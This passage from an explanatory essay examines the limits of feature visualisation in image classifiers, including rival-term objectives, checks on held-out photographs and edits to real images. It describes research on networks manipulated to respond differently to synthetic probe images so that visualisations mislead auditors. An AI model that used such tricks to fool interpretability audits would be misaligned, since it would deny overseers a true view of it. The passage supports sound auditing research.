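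These theorems are worst-case results. They imply only that some other unit would have misled the people in the prediction experiments, so they are consistent with those people doing better than chance. Nobody knows how often training produces such misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues found a hint that people are less likely to be misled about simpler units. Among 84 units in GoogLeNet, people did better on those where the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). However, a measure of straightness over the whole search showed no relation to how well people did.

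Another response is to map more of a unit's function than its peak, because the image that excites a unit most cannot show which changes do not affect it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible while the unit's response stays the same. In networks trained to resist malicious changes, people found the resulting images much harder to classify when the method varied the representation in deep layers. Ordinary networks showed the opposite trend.

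### What a rival term changes

A contrastive objective measures the rivals only at the finished image. Suppose that an image activates "hartebeest" at 12 and "impala" at 0, and that researchers then count how many of 1,000 new photographs activate the "hartebeest" unit above some cut-off:

| Photographs | Total | Above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Hartebeests | 100 | 90 |
| Impalas | 100 | 70 |
| Everything else | 800 | 8 |

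With these invented numbers, 42% of the photographs that activate the unit show impalas. The synthetic image shows that an input can separate the two units, but not how rarely ordinary inputs do. The theorems apply here too, because the target's activation minus its rivals' activations is also a function of the image, and the search finds only the maximum of that function.

Suppression may even make an image less faithful. If two units usually respond to the same photographs, an image that fully separates them may need a combination of features that no photograph contains. Training did not directly constrain how the network responds to such an image. One could measure the effect by making images with and without the penalty and comparing them on Geirhos and colleagues' scale.

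Nor does a rival term reliably protect against manipulation. In the network with the shifted pictures, every output unit copies another one whenever the input is synthetic, and so do its rivals. Log-softmax would therefore produce a highly selective image of the wrong class. It would do better against a manipulation that adds the same decoy signal $c(x)$ to every unit, because the weights $s_j$ add up to 1 and the decoy cancels:

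$$\nabla(a_i + c) - \sum_j s_j \nabla(a_j + c) = \nabla a_i - \sum_j s_j \nabla a_j$$

But a manipulator can also target the contrastive score itself. In a toy experiment with two classes, Bareeva and colleagues manipulated a softmax output, which already depends on the other class.

### Checks on ordinary inputs

#### Held-out photographs

The most direct check is to run the network on photographs that were not used to choose the target, the rivals or the prior, and to record the activations of the target and every rival on each one. If the concepts have labels, a useful summary is the probability that a random photograph of the target concept activates the target unit more than a random photograph of a rival concept does. This probability is 1 if the unit separates the two concepts perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. In the antelope example, it would show that the unit is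 less selective than its image suggests. For hidden units without labels, one can count how often a rival is active when the target is.

The photographs should cover the whole range of activations, because manipulation can change the top images while leaving most of the ranking intact. People who had learned a unit's extremes could also predict little about photographs at the 99th percentile.

#### Other starting points and other rivals

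Features that appear from only one starting image may be accidents of the search. But agreement between runs is weak evidence of faithfulness. Bareeva and colleagues ran the search 100 times from random starts on their manipulated ResNet-50, and the results hardly varied. Their method assumes that the manipulator knows what kind of starting image the auditor will use, so an unusual start might avoid the manipulation. An unusual start would not have worked against the silent units of Geirhos and colleagues, whose decoy also appeared when the search started from a photograph.

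The list of rivals also needs to be varied. If a feature disappears when one rival is removed from the list, it probably comes from the comparison with that rival, as the noodles did in the comparison of woks and frying pans.

#### Other priors

Comparing images made with several unrelated priors can reveal content that one prior added, but only if the images activate the target about equally. Otherwise, a difference in activation strength could be mistaken for a difference in content.

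The priors have to be very different. When Geirhos and colleagues switched off all the random shifts and rotations, the images changed substantially, but the classifier they had added still labelled them synthetic. Bareeva and colleagues have preliminary evidence that their manipulation also works on MACO. A diffusion model might expose the doughnut circuit better, because the classifier could label its realistic images as photographs and let the feather unit's activation through.

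#### Edits to real images

A synthetic image suggests a feature, and editing photographs can test whether that feature matters on ordinary inputs. The procedure is to add the feature to some photographs or remove it from others, make a control edit of the same size in the same place, and compare the activations:

$$\text{effect} = a(\text{edited}) - a(\text{control})$$

Measuring this for the target and for each rival also tests selectivity. In the husky photographs, using the black patch as the control cuts the apparent effect of the grass on "husky" from −0.048 to −0.026 and raises its effect on "Malamute" from 0.020 to 0.029. Editing would also resolve the case of the cow in the meadow, because a grass detector stays active when the cow is removed.

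When a feature is hard to edit into a photograph, one can generate new images instead. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a procedure for neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that turns a written hypothesis about a neuron into prompts for an image generator, then tests whether the new images change the neuron's activity in the predicted direction. The procedure tries different positions, rotations and sizes of each image to suit the neuron, and does the same with random photographs as a control. Without that control, an image could score well merely because the procedure had tried many versions of it.

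### Which uses survive

Defenders of feature visualisation never offered it as proof on its own. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and that people should combine it with other tools. On this view, an image is a source of hypotheses, and a misleading image wastes only the time it takes to test the hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, recommending visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside real examples.

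The same 2017 article also made the stronger claim that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from mere correlations. The difference in processing counts against this claim for natural images, because a pattern that causes a response along one path may not cause it along another.

The defence also fails for audits of a network that someone else trained. If the image falsely shows a penguin, the auditor has no reason to test the feature on rifles. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator should not rely on visualisations of a supplier's network.

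The images are still useful for exploring one's own network. When Görgün and colleagues visualised the hidden units that contribute most to "pineapple", they saw collections of fruit and suspected that the network had learned these from its training photographs. Showing the network photographs of a single pineapple, and of fruit bowls without one, would test this.

Synthetic images can also support conclusions drawn from other evidence. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used them to examine directions trained to represent known concepts, such as "boat" and "horse". The images were sometimes hard to interpret, but they contained exaggerated features of the intended concepts and were consistent with the real examples that best matched each direction.

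An image's faithfulness to the network matters less when the aim is to produce a response than when it is to explain one. When neuroscientists used an image to push a site in a monkey's visual cortex beyond its natural maximum response, they could tell from the recording whether the image had worked.
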